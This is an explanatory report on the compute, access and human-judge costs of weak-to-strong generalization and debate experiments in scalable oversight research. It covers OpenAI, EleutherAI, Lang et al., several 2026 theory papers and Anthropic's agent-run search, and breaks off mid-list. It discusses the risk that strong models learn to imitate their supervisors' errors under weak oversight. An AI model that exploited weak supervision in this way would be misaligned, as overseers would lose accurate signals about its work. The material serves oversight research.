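# Compute demands of weak-to-strong generalization and debate experiments

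## What the experiments measure and what they use up

Scalable oversight research develops methods for supervising AI systems on work that the supervisor cannot reliably check unaided. Developers shape the behaviour of language models largely through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and training makes the highly rated kinds of answer more likely. This works only if people can tell good answers from bad ones. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2023) gives the example of a model that writes a million lines of complicated code. A reviewer who cannot follow the code cannot tell whether it does what the user wanted or is safe to run, so a high rating rewards code that merely looks right.

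When even experts cannot settle the answer to a question, experimenters have no answer key and cannot tell whether a new method of supervision did better than the old one, as Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) note in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. Researchers therefore pick questions with known answers and hide the answers from the supervisor, a weak model or a person without the relevant expertise who stands in for humanity. Julian Michael, in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, described the version with people, called sandwiching, in which a non-expert supervises an AI system with the help of some method and the experimenter checks whether the non-expert's decisions are as good as an expert's. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, replaced the non-experts with models to save money and time.

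Two kinds of experiment follow this plan. Weak-to-strong experiments leave the supervision poor and test whether the strong model still ends up better than its supervisor. Debate experiments try to improve the supervision by showing the supervisor arguments for both answers.

### One weak-to-strong run

Suppose an experimenter has 40,000 questions, each with a proposed answer and a label marking that answer right or wrong, and a separate set of test questions. The experimenter splits the 40,000 in half and uses the first half, with its correct labels, to fine-tune a small model, the weak supervisor. Fine-tuning means further training an existing model on a small specialised dataset. The weak supervisor then labels the second half, getting some labels wrong. A large model, the strong student, trains only on the weak supervisor's labels. Finally, a fresh copy of the large model trains on correct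 labels. Its test score is the ceiling, an estimate of how well the large model can do the task under perfect supervision. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) follows this procedure, which Burns and colleagues set out two years earlier.

The student may outperform its supervisor because of pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns from a vast body of text. If the student can already tell right answers from wrong ones, the weak labels only have to identify the task, and brief training may teach it the task without the supervisor's errors. With unlimited data and a perfect fit to the labels, it would reproduce every error.

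The usual score for such a run is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

Suppose the weak supervisor gets 60% of the test questions right, the student 72% and the ceiling model 80%. The student has closed 12 points of the 20-point gap between supervisor and ceiling, so its PGR is 0.6. PGR is 0 if the student only matches its supervisor and 1 if it matches the ceiling. It can also fall outside this range. For example, a student that does worse than its supervisor has a negative PGR.

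PGR is less reliable when its denominator, the gap between the weak supervisor's score and the ceiling, is small. On a test of 1,000 questions, sampling error alone gives the student's 72% a standard error of about 1.4 points, which moves PGR by 0.07. If the weak supervisor instead scores 78%, the ceiling 80% and the student 79.2%, PGR is again 0.6, but a standard error of 1.3 points in the student's score now moves it by about 0.64, enough to put it below 0 or above 1. Errors in the other two scores add to the uncertainty, since they can shrink the denominator to almost zero.

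Mallen and colleagues used a version of PGR to compare methods of reading correct answers out of a model's internal activity. On one of their datasets, the floor and the ceiling both rounded to 0.64, so PGR ranged from 5.38 for one method to −23.80 for another. PGR has no sensible meaning when the weak model beats the ceiling, and *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) treats it as invalid in that case. *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* (2024) found no informative pattern in how PGR varied across weak models and used plain accuracy instead. PGR is therefore hard to interpret without the three accuracies used to calculate it.

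The same weakness limits the choice of models. For *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues wanted a pair of models with a substantial gap between them. The weak model had to do better than chance, and both models had to be small enough for each fine-tuning run to finish within two hours.

Even a well-measured PGR comes from an analogy, and Burns and colleagues named two reasons the analogy may make the results look too good. Future models will probably be very good at predicting what people say, so they may copy human errors more readily than today's students copy the errors of a small model. Pretraining text also contains many human answers to questions like the ones in the tests, so it may be easy to bring out abilities in a strong student that people have already shown, and much harder to bring out abilities that no person has shown.

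### One debate and one consultancy

A debate has two debaters, usually copies of one model, and a judge, who may be a person or a weaker model. For example, the question might be why the captain in a short story turned the ship around. The experimenter assigns one debater the correct answer, that an engineer was hurt, and the other a wrong answer, that fuel was low. In the default set-up of Kenton and colleagues, the debaters argue for three rounds and can see the earlier rounds. The judge then reads the transcript and picks an answer.

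Only the debaters can read the story, which runs to 5,000 to 8,000 words in the experiments Michael described. This information asymmetry weakens the judge artificially, since the judge might well answer correctly after reading the story. To keep the debaters from inventing evidence, a tool checks whether each passage they quote occurs in the text. The debater with the false answer can still quote a real line about the fuel gauge out of context, but the other debater can supply the context.

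Consultancy is the comparison condition for debate. A single model, the consultant, argues for one answer while the judge questions it, and the experimenter assigns it the wrong answer half the time. A judge who believes every consultant therefore scores 50%, the same as a judge who guesses. The design imitates a bad case of RLHF, in which the human rater can't tell true from false and hears only the model's side. Kenton and colleagues concede that this makes consultancy a fairly easy baseline to beat, because a model free to choose its side would usually choose the correct one. They therefore also compare debate with direct answering, in which the judge decides alone. On story questions, they test direct answering both with and without the text. Comparing debate with the version without the text shows how much the arguments helped, while the other comparison shows how much accuracy the judge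 lost by not reading the story.

Removing the information asymmetry leaves the protocol much the same but changes what the experiment tests. If the judge and the debaters all see the same mathematics problem and two candidate solutions, the judge's only handicap is a capability gap, meaning it is worse at mathematics than the debaters. Verified quotations don't help here, so the judge has to follow the argument. This is closer to the situation that worries researchers, since a person supervising a far more capable system could have all the documents and still not understand them.

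Many of these studies are inference-only, meaning they prompt existing models without training any. They measure how well a judge does with the arguments that models produce today. They don't test whether training a model to win debates would make it more truthful, which would take more compute to find out.

### Operations, minutes and dollars

Two rules of thumb cover most of the computing bill. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, derived them by counting arithmetic. A language model handles text in tokens, pieces of a word or so, and passing one token through the model takes about one multiplication and one addition for each parameter, the adjustable numbers that make up the model. Reading or writing text thus costs about 2 × parameters operations per token. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how to change the parameters. For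 each matrix multiplication on the way forward, the backward pass needs two of the same size, as the online textbook chapter How To Scale Your Model's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know* shows, so it costs another 4 × parameters. Training therefore takes:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The rule leaves out the computation that relates each token to the others in a long text. *Compute-Constrained Data Selection* (2024) gives a fuller count, which is 12% and 13% higher for two Llama 2 models at a length of 4,096 tokens. That difference matters little for a rough estimate. Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters on any one token, and only those parameters count.

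For example, if the student trains twice on the 20,000 questions in its half of the data, at 250 tokens each, it processes 10 million tokens. For a student with 4 billion parameters, fine-tuning then takes 6 × 4 billion × 10 million, or about 2.4 × 10^17 operations.

Dividing the number of operations by the speed of the hardware gives the running time, as EleutherAI's *transformer math* sets out. A modern data-centre GPU, the type of chip that does most AI computation, performs roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second in training. Figures for two chips support this estimate. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) gives the Nvidia H100 a peak of 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second, and *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) cites 38 to 43% of peak for the training of Llama 3.1. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives only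 18 to 21% for pretraining on the newer B300, but that chip's peak is more than twice as high. At 4 × 10^14 operations per second, the illustrated run takes ten minutes and costs about 26 cents at the H100 rental rate of $1.55 an hour listed in SemiAnalysis' *B200 vs H100*. Small jobs often use a chip less efficiently than large training runs do, so the real time may be several times longer.

Training a supervisor of half a billion parameters and having it label the data adds about 3.5 × 10^16 operations to the student's compute, and the ceiling model takes as much compute as the student. The full run takes about 5.2 × 10^17 operations, or 21 minutes. The student and the ceiling model, both copies of the larger model, account for 93% of it.

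One pair yields one PGR. To see how the result changes with size, researchers train every smaller model's supervision into every larger model, and k sizes give k(k − 1)/2 weak-strong pairs. They repeat this for each dataset and each seed, the random starting point of a training run. Each size also needs a run on correct labels, which can serve both as a supervisor for larger models and as the ceiling for students of its own size. (A stricter design that uses separate data for the two purposes adds k − 2 runs.) Mallen and colleagues fine-tuned six sizes of Pythia, a family of models that anyone can download, for their own experiments. A full weak-to-strong grid on those six sizes would have 15 pairs and 21 training runs. At 10 million tokens a run, the operations would divide up like this:

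| Parameters (billions) | Runs on correct labels | Runs on weaker models' labels | Share of operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.41 | 1 | 0 | 0.3% |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.6% |
| 1.4 | 1 | 2 | 3.4% |
| 2.8 | 1 | 3 | 9.0% |
| 6.9 | 1 | 4 | 27.8% |
| 12 | 1 | 5 | 57.9% |

The largest model adds the most to the cost because each of its runs is the most expensive and it has the most possible supervisors. The grid takes about five GPU-hours. Running it on twenty datasets with three seeds each takes around 310 GPU-hours, or about $480 at the same rental rate. Adding a seventh model with 120 billion parameters would multiply the cost nearly eightfold.

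Running a debate once takes less compute, but it involves more model calls than it might seem. A debate with two debaters, three rounds and one verdict takes seven calls. If each debater drafts four versions of every speech and a model picks the most persuasive, as in the main experiments of Kenton and colleagues, the count rises to at least 31. Their study used about 5 million calls in all. Most of the tokens are input. With a 10,000-token story and one draft per speech, the debaters process about 65,000 tokens, nearly all of them from reading the story again for each speech. For debaters with 70 billion parameters, that is about 9 × 10^15 operations, or 23 seconds of GPU time, so a thousand such debates take a little over six GPU-hours. Software that stores the processed story between speeches can avoid much of this repetition.

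Generating text takes longer than you would expect from the number of operations. A GPU that produces one text at a time must fetch every parameter from memory for each new token. At two bytes per parameter, it performs about one operation per byte fetched. On the H100 variant in *Dissecting GPU Utilization for LLM Inference on Nvidia Hopper* (2026), memory is the bottleneck for any work below about 214 operations per byte. Running many debates in parallel lets them share each fetch, which reduces the GPU time per debate.

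### Four separate needs

Computation is the easiest requirement to price, and it is hardly an obstacle for small models. The costs above are low because they exclude pretraining, which someone else has already paid for. Pretraining the same 4-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens would take 100,000 times as many operations as the ten-minute run.

Access to strong models depends on permission as much as money. An inference-only debate needs just a model's outputs, which companies sell. A weak-to-strong run changes the student's parameters, so the experimenter needs either an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and train, or the owner's consent. Access can also be partial. Kenton and colleagues, who worked at Google DeepMind, could not get the probabilities that their debater model assigned to its own words, so they had to choose among draft speeches by a different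 method from the one earlier researchers had used. Burns and colleagues cite as an advantage that their design can use any pair of weak and strong models, without expensive state-of-the-art ones. The experiment can be run with two small models, but the result is then only a proxy for the supervision of much stronger ones.

Measuring a trend rather than a single score also requires a family of models in a range of sizes. The models should share an architecture and training data, as those in OpenAI's 2023 experiments did; otherwise a difference between two students may come from their training data rather than their size. Renting more GPUs does not supply a missing size, so the trend stops at the largest model in the family that has been released.

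Debate experiments with human judges also use up the judges' time. If a person takes 15 minutes to read and decide one debate, a thousand verdicts take 250 hours, while generating the arguments takes six hours of GPU time. A judge who has seen the evidence on a question in a debate cannot judge the same question fresh under consultancy, so a fair comparison needs more questions or more people. Weak-to-strong runs need no human judges, and debate studies can use a model as the judge, but then it is unknown whether people would have decided the same way. Michael expected that making debate competitive as a training method would take human feedback on the scale that developers already use for RLHF, and that the work might best suit organisations with large resources.

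## OpenAI's 2023 weak-to-strong experiments and their repetition on open models

Burns and colleagues ran the original weak-to-strong experiments at OpenAI and published them in December 2023. They used base models from the GPT-4 family, which are pretrained models without the later training that turns a model into a chatbot. The models' pretraining compute spanned seven orders of magnitude, and the largest model was GPT-4. A "GPT-2-level" supervisor in these experiments is a small member of this family, not the GPT-2 model that OpenAI released in 2019.

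### Language, chess and reward modelling

The language tasks came from 22 public datasets on subjects such as science, sentiment and ethics. Burns and colleagues turned each dataset into yes-or-no questions, such as whether a proposed answer to a science question is correct, so that guessing scores 50%. For chess, they used puzzles from the website Lichess, in which the model is given the moves of a game so far and must produce the best next move. The weak supervisor trained on 50,000 puzzles and labelled another 50,000 for the student.

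The remaining task, reward modelling, is the closest to what developers do in practice. In RLHF, a reward model learns to predict which of two chatbot answers a human rater would prefer, and the chatbot is then trained to score well on it. Burns and colleagues used the preference data behind ChatGPT's reward models. They measured how accurately the student predicted the raters' choices but did not use it to train a chatbot.

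| Task | PGR after plain training on weak labels | Effect of a larger student on PGR | What raised PGR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language datasets | Above 0.2 even with very weak supervisors; often above 0.5 for the largest students | Rises | Confidence loss |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the smallest supervisors; can exceed 0.4 when the two models are close in size | Falls | Bootstrapping |
| ChatGPT reward modelling | About 0.1; almost never above 0.2 | Little change | Extra training on the text of the conversations |

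Students beat their supervisors in nearly every combination of sizes. A larger supervisor raised PGR on both the language and chess tasks, but a larger student had opposite effects on PGR in the two, so a trend measured on one kind of task does not reliably predict the trend on another.

In the chess experiments, some students with very weak supervisors solved fewer puzzles than the same base model did without fine-tuning. The base models' pretraining data included many chess games, all between fairly strong players, and fine-tuning on bad labels reduced the ability these students already had. PGR doesn't measure this loss because it compares a student only with its supervisor and its ceiling, so a student can have a positive PGR and still be worse than its base model.

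The weakest results were on reward modelling. Burns and colleagues concluded that RLHF in its present form would probably scale poorly to models that outperform people.

### Confidence, smaller steps and early stopping

In plain training, the student's target on each question is the weak supervisor's label, a probability between 0 and 1. The auxiliary confidence loss mixes in the student's own opinion:

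target = (1 − α) × weak label + α × student's own verdict

The student's verdict is its current prediction rounded to 0 or 1, with the cut-off set so that half of the examples in each batch round to each value. The weight α starts at 0 and rises over the first fifth of training to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others.

Suppose the supervisor gives an answer a 30% chance of being correct and the student gives it 80%. Plain training pulls the student's estimate towards 0.3, and so towards rating the answer as wrong. With α at 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1, or 0.825, so the student continues to rate the answer as correct. This helps if the student is usually right when it disagrees with its supervisor, but the formula doesn't test for that. The moving cut-off also uses the fact that right and wrong answers are equally common, and Burns and colleagues considered it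 practical only for tasks with a few possible answers.

With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR on the language datasets from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. With smaller students, it did slightly worse than plain training. A group with only small models could therefore have seen no benefit and reasonably dropped the method. Burns and colleagues also said in their announcement that the method did not yet work on the ChatGPT preference data.

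Bootstrapping replaces one large gap in size between supervisor and student with several small ones. The smallest model labels data for a somewhat larger model, which then labels fresh data for the next, and so on up to the final student. For chess, Burns and colleagues used two intermediate sizes and a new set of 50,000 puzzles at each step. PGR rose, most for the largest students, as expected on a task where plain training works only when the gap is small. In preliminary trials, bootstrapping gave only small improvements on the language tasks and none on reward modelling. It also requires a family of models that includes the intermediate sizes.

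On reward modelling, first training the student to predict the text of the ChatGPT conversations, without the raters' preferences, raised PGR by roughly 0.1 to 0.2. Stopping the training early also helped. When the gap between the models was large, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell before it had seen all the data once, because it had begun to learn the supervisor's errors. Together the two changes brought PGR to between 0.3 and 0.4. However, Burns and colleagues found the best stopping point by checking against the correct labels, which a real supervisor would not have, so they did not count this kind of early stopping as a valid method.

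### What OpenAI disclosed

Burns and colleagues give enough detail for anyone to follow their procedure, including the 22 language datasets, the batch sizes, the number of passes through the data and the full formula for the confidence loss. Repeating the experiments exactly is harder because the GPT-4 base models and the ChatGPT preference data belong to OpenAI. The plots also identify the language datasets only by number, "for confidentiality", so a reader cannot match a curve to its dataset. The paper reports compute only as a fraction of what GPT-4 took.

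A rough estimate is still possible if GPT-4 has about 2 trillion parameters, as EleutherAI's interpretability team assumed in its own experiments, described below. Fine-tuning a model of that size on 10 million tokens, as in the earlier example, takes 1.2 × 10^20 operations, or about 83 GPU-hours. Training one student and one ceiling model for each of the 22 datasets would take around 3,700 GPU-hours and cost about $5,700 at the rental rate used earlier. The figure would be lower if GPT-4 uses only some of its parameters on each token, and higher with several supervisors per student. Either way, a university department could have afforded the computation, but it would not have had access to the GPT-4 base model.

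OpenAI's researchers also saved compute. They tuned their methods only on the smaller models and eight of the datasets, and held out GPT-4 for testing. They did much of their early exploration with linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a frozen model's internal activations. Training a probe is much faster than training the whole model. Both the confidence loss and bootstrapping first showed promise in these experiments. Small experiments therefore led to methods that worked on GPT-4, but the team had also tried many other ideas that helped little, and it could run the large models to find out which ideas worked at that scale.

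Alongside the paper, Ecoffet, Joglekar and colleagues released public code for running the classification experiments on downloadable models. One example command uses GPT-2 medium to supervise GPT-2 large on science questions. OpenAI also announced $10 million in grants for alignment research.

### Will future models copy their supervisors?

The concern is that future models may copy human errors because training rewards agreement with the labels. A student can agree with the labels by doing the task well or by predicting what its supervisor would say. These strategies give different answers only on questions the supervisor gets wrong, where predicting the supervisor fits the labels better. A student equally good at both should therefore learn to imitate its supervisor, which would give a PGR of 0.

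In the 2023 experiments, Burns and colleagues found that larger student models repeated their supervisors' mistakes less often than smaller ones did, although they had more capacity to learn those mistakes. Pretraining had not specifically taught the students to predict the errors of a small language model. But a model that has learned from human writing how a tired reviewer misjudges code may more easily reproduce the reviewer's answer than give the correct one.

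Burns and colleagues tested what happens when imitating the supervisor is trivial. They added a line to every prompt that stated the supervisor's verdict and asked the student what it thought. Average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002 with plain training, and from around 0.8 to 0.05 with the confidence loss, even though the student's knowledge of the tasks had not changed. This is an extreme case, since human supervisors will not usually write their verdict into the question, but it shows that a strong student's knowledge is not enough by itself for weak-to-strong generalization.

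They also compared supervisors that were equally accurate but made different kinds of mistakes. In one version, they flipped some correct labels at random. In others, they flipped the labels on the longest questions or on the questions where the ceiling model was least sure. PGR varied widely between these versions. When the errors were random, students often kept improving throughout training because there was no pattern to learn. Students quickly learned errors tied to question length. People's errors surely have patterns, which may be quite different from those in a small model's errors.

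### Were the skills already in the training text?

Prompting results give some support to the other concern, that base models have already read human answers to questions like those in the tests. With only five correctly answered examples in the prompt and no fine-tuning, the largest models in Burns and colleagues' experiments did about as well on many tasks as they did after fine-tuning on correct labels.

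A model that surpasses people might acquire skills without human examples, for instance through reinforcement learning. Burns and colleagues tested part of this problem with images. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, labelled photographs for two newer models that had been pretrained with DINO, a method that uses images without category labels. AlexNet classified 56.6% of the photographs correctly. The larger student reached 64.2% against a ceiling of 74.9%, a PGR of 0.42, and the smaller student had a PGR of 0.58. So a student can outperform its supervisor without having seen labels in pretraining. But people can recognise the categories in these photographs, so the test provides little evidence about skills that no person has.

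### EleutherAI's repetition with Qwen and Llama

EleutherAI repeated the language experiments with two open-weight models from different developers, using the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen1.5 to supervise the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. The team used 25 datasets, counting SciQ, a set of science questions, once with supporting evidence and once without. Two of the 25 were the team's own, and the rest were OpenAI's. The team fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. It measured performance with ROC AUC instead of accuracy. ROC AUC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen correct example above a randomly chosen incorrect one.

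The student beat its supervisor on 21 of the 25 datasets. On the other four, the supervisor, the student and the ceiling model all scored above 0.999, which left no gap to recover. The basic effect therefore does not depend on OpenAI's models, or on the supervisor and student sharing an architecture and pretraining data.

The experiments were small. If each student had trained on 20,000 questions of 250 tokens for three epochs, as in EleutherAI's set-up, one run would take about half an hour on a single GPU. Training the supervisors, students and ceiling models for all 25 datasets would take about 26 GPU-hours and cost about $40, before any savings from LoRA.

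At that price the team could try many variations, and almost none of them helped:

- In strong-to-strong training, the student relabelled its own training data and a fresh copy of the model trained on the new labels. Two rounds of this brought no consistent gain.
- Two alternative loss functions, one that penalised uncertain predictions and one that trained only on examples the student was unsure of, did not convincingly beat plain training.
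- Simple classifiers that read Llama's internal activity did worse than the ordinary student on many datasets. This held whether the team used them to answer the questions, to relabel the data or to throw out the tenth of the labels that looked most doubtful.

The confidence loss outperformed plain training on 16 of the 21 datasets, but its slight average improvement was not statistically significant (p = 0.135 on one test and 0.079 on another).

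EleutherAI suggested that plain training may already bring out nearly everything Llama 3 knows about these tasks. It also suggested that the models may have been too small and too close in size. Under its assumption about GPT-4's size, and if training data grows in proportion to a model's parameters, pretraining compute grows with the square of the parameter count. Llama 3 8B would then have taken about 256 times the compute of its supervisor, compared with a factor of up to ten million at OpenAI. This estimate is loose because developers often train small models on far more text than the rule implies. The confidence loss also makes little difference in the comparable region of OpenAI's results. The two sets of results are therefore compatible, and EleutherAI warned that its negative findings might not hold for larger models. Its experiment is good evidence that students outperform their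 supervisors, but it can't settle much about which methods will help a much stronger student.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also repeated the experiments on open-weight models, and found that students gained more on tasks where their answers were less similar to their supervisor's. How similar the answers were depended mostly on the task.

### Adding debate to the weak labels

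In *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2025) tried to improve the supervisor with arguments from the strong model before using it to train the student, a step OpenAI's experiments did not include. They used a 7-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen family as the supervisor and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model as the student, on four datasets.

Two copies of the larger model debate whether a proposed answer is correct, taking three turns in total. The small model then trains on questions paired with these transcripts and correct labels. Lang and colleagues trained four small models this way, each with its own set of debates, and averaged their predictions to produce the weak labels. The large model then trained on those labels as usual.

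Debate raised PGR on all four datasets. On SciQ it rose from 0.44 with plain training to 0.76, and on a set of human preferences from 0.35 to 0.70. The differences in accuracy were small. On SciQ the supervisor scored 90.0% and the ceiling model 93.4%, a gap of 3.4 points, and debate raised the student's score from 91.5% to 92.6%. If the test had 1,000 questions, each of those scores would have a standard error of nearly 0.9 points. On the human preferences the supervisor scored 48.8% and the ceiling model 50.8%. Both scores are close to chance, so the PGR of 0.70 on that dataset is meaningless.

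Most of the improvement came from using four sets of debates. With a single small model and one set, accuracy was at most 0.2 points above plain training on any of the four datasets. Averaging over four sets added 0.4 to 0.9 points. Training four small models on the same transcripts helped much less, so the variety of the arguments seems to matter.

Lang and colleagues ran all their experiments on one machine with eight A100 GPUs. They list the small gap between their supervisor and student models and the amount of compute used by the debates as limitations. They could not widen the gap by choosing a much smaller supervisor, because they judged the GPT-2 models too weak to use the arguments. Combining debate with weak-to-strong training therefore needs a supervisor capable enough to use the arguments, so a wide gap requires a larger student.

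### What has to carry over from a small model

Experiments on small models would be more useful if researchers knew which conditions produce the effect and could check whether a larger model meets them. Several theoretical papers from 2026 propose such conditions for settings much simpler than a language model.

In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) study a student that has to find one hidden direction. Each input is a long list of random numbers, and the right answer depends only on how far the input extends along that direction. They model pretraining as finding the direction along which unlabelled inputs vary most. If the task is hard enough and the number of examples grows only in proportion to the length of the inputs, a student that starts from a random direction stays close to useless even with correct labels. If pretraining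 has brought the student close enough to the hidden direction, training on weak labels brings it closer, until the supervisor's bias stops further progress.

The proof assumes that the dominant direction in the unlabelled data is strong enough to detect and close to the one that matters for the task, that the supervisor's bias is limited, and that the learning rate is small. It also covers only starting points near the right direction, within 0.6 to 6.1 degrees in the three examples that Yao and colleagues worked out, although simulations succeeded from as far away as about 50 degrees. The bound shows that the student outperforms the supervisor only if the supervisor lies outside this favourable region. Yao and colleagues argue that nothing guarantees the supervisor lies inside it, which is weaker than showing that it lies outside.

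The experiments on real language models are more persuasive. They used 154 pretraining checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B, and trained each on labels from a model with about a billion parameters. The tasks were to predict which of two answers is more helpful, or which is more harmless. All checkpoints of a model are the same size, so any difference between them had to come from pretraining. Roughly the first 15 Pythia checkpoints failed to beat their supervisor. Accuracy then climbed and eventually levelled off. The accuracy of a linear probe trained for the task on the student's internal activations predicted the outcome better than the usual measure of pretraining progress did. For Pythia on the harmlessness data, probe accuracy accounted for about 90% of the variation.

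If that holds more widely, a failure on a small model may only mean that the model has not yet learned to represent the task. A researcher could check this with a probe, which takes little compute, before drawing conclusions about larger models. However, the evidence comes from students of about 7 billion parameters and two preference datasets. Yao and colleagues also trained only a linear layer on top of the frozen student, so it would not be surprising if it did best where the task is linearly readable.

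Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, study a two-layer student network whose internal features can change during training. The student already encodes which small region of its input space contains the relevant feature, but not the feature itself. They prove that training on weak labels finds the feature, and that the number of examples needed depends on the size of that region, not the whole input space. The student also keeps its features for other tasks, which ordinary fine-tuning can overwrite.

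This fits the idea that weak labels bring out knowledge the student already has, but the result depends heavily on its assumptions. The supervisor must have learned the target feature almost perfectly. The training questions must come from the student's own distribution and fall almost entirely within the relevant region, whereas Burns and colleagues used fixed datasets. The only experiments are on synthetic data. "Stronger than the supervisor" also means something different here. The supervisor's errors limit how precisely the student can find the target feature. The student is stronger because it retains other abilities that the supervisor never had, which PGR on a single task would not measure.

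Neither paper explains why equally accurate supervisors should produce such different students, as they did at OpenAI. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, give an exact answer for linear students that learn by minimising squared error. Such a student can represent some patterns and not others. It inherits the part of the supervisor's error that it can represent and filters out the rest. In the simplest case:

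student's error = inherited part of the supervisor's error + the error left after training on correct labels

The student beats its supervisor when the part of the supervisor's error that it filters out is larger than the error it would have made anyway. In one of Li and Cai's examples, the supervisors have an average squared error of 5 in two situations. The student's error depends only on whether it can represent the supervisors' larger mistakes, and is 6 if it can and 3 if it cannot.

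A larger student can usually represent more patterns, which lowers the error it would make with correct labels but may also let it learn mistakes from its supervisor that a smaller student filtered out. Which effect is larger depends on the particular mistakes, so the PGR of one pair of models, such as a small-model proxy, does not determine the PGR of another, even with the same supervisor. Language models are not linear students, but OpenAI's results with altered labels and the opposite trends on chess and language tasks are what one would expect if something similar happens in them.

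The amount of training data also matters. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) examines linear regression in which the student has the same capacity as its teacher, so any advantage must come from something other than capacity. It treats the number of examples the teacher labels as a central quantity. When the student has more capacity, both that capacity and the number of examples matter. Using a larger student with the same dataset therefore changes more than one thing at a time.

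Li and Cai also prove that no amount of unlabelled data can, in general, reveal whether the student has improved on its supervisor or which of several supervisors it should learn from. Without correct labels, two situations that call for opposite choices can look identical. EleutherAI reached a similar view from its experiments, where results varied so much between datasets that anyone using the method would need trustworthy labels to check the outcome. In Li and Cai's setting, the number of correct labels needed to choose between supervisors depends on how many differences between them remain unresolved, not on the student's complexity. Even a very large student would therefore need only a few correct labels, as long as someone can still produce labels that are known to be right.

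## Anthropic's automated weak-to-strong research on two small models

In April 2026, Anthropic published research in which AI agents searched for weak-to-strong methods. Wen and colleagues gave the problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, which proposed ideas, wrote code, trained models and decided what to try next. The problem suits automation because every attempt gets a single score, PGR, which is the share of the gap between supervisor and ceiling that the student closes. Most alignment problems have no such measure, as Anthropic notes in its summary of the work, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026).

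### Why the models had to be small

The weak supervisor was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, with half a billion parameters, and the strong student was Qwen3-4B-Base, with 4 billion. Both models are open-weight, like those used in all projects of Anthropic's Fellows Program, where Wen and colleagues did part of the work. Each fine-tuning run was limited to two hours, which matters more in a search than in a single experiment because each result guides the next attempt. The agents worked for 800 hours in total, enough for 400 two-hour runs one after another but only 16 two-day runs.

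The main task was to pick the better of two chatbot answers. Two others were to judge whether a maths solution was correct and whether a program was correct. Each task had two test sets, one similar to the training data and one different from it. The second chat set came from two separate reward-model benchmarks, and the second coding set had harder problems than the training data.

### Seven days of tuning and five days of search

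Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four published methods on the chat task:

- training on all the weak labels
- training only on the labels the supervisor was confident about
- drawing on the student's own untrained judgements
- using reinforcement learning to teach the student to write critiques that help the supervisor

Their best PGR was 0.23. The agents then started with the code for these methods and a server that scored their predictions. Each worked separately but could read the others' findings and copy their code. After five days, they reached a PGR of 0.97.

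The search cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour, for Claude's tokens and model training. Wen and colleagues do not report the two costs separately, but Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, put the token cost of a similar agent at roughly $4 an hour. At that rate, Claude would account for about $3,200 of the total and model training for the rest. The total excludes the salaries of the people who built the datasets and the scoring server, a second team of nine agents that Wen and colleagues ran for comparison, and the development runs in which they learned how to set the agents up.

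If the two human researchers worked eight hours a day, they put in 112 hours, a seventh of the agents' total. At the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid human researchers, that time would have cost $16,800, close to the cost of the agents' whole search. The two researchers also tuned existing methods, while the agents were free to invent new ones. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) therefore lists the result as an improvement over a "bounded human comparison". The result shows that a large automated search can find much better methods than a week of human tuning, but not how people would have done with 800 hours and the same freedom.

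Whether a task has a score also matters. Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 two open research questions, with six days and thousands of dollars for each. The agents handled all the engineering, but the researchers who had written unpublished papers on the same questions rejected both of the agents' papers.

The agents' starting instructions also affected their results. Each of the nine began with a different, deliberately vague suggestion, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the training data. The second team had no suggestions and soon focused on a few ideas, mainly training the student on its own predictions. It made much less progress, though it still reached almost three times the human score. In development runs, a fixed research workflow also lowered performance. Without one, the agents ran low-compute tests of an idea before starting full training.

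### What the agents found

Wen and colleagues describe five of the methods in detail:

| Method | What it does | PGR on the chat task |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency search with evolution strategy | Favours examples where a pattern in the student's internal activity agrees with the weak label, then makes random changes to the student and moves towards those that make its answers more confident and less dependent on their order | 0.93 |
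| Posterior label modelling | Estimates how likely each weak label is to be wrong and corrects it | 0.78 |
| Overlap density | Keeps the half of the examples whose weak labels best fit the way the student represents similar examples | 0.75 |
| Two-phase curriculum | Trains on the half of the labels the supervisor is most confident about, then on all of them with smaller steps | 0.68 |
| Learnability weighting | Softens the labels on examples from which the student learns least | 0.62 |

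The two-phase curriculum is close to training only on confident labels, a method the researchers had tuned that scored no more than 0.23. The difference in scores may come partly from training details rather than the idea itself, and partly from the number of attempts the agents could make.

Posterior label modelling is the method that Wen and colleagues later tried on a much larger model. It treats each weak label as evidence that may be wrong, and works as follows:

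1. The untrained student compares the two answers, A and B. It does this with several wordings of the question and with the answers in both orders, perhaps six versions in all. Each version yields a margin, which measures how much more probable the student finds one answer than the other. The average margin is the student's initial opinion, and the spread of the margins indicates how stable that opinion is.
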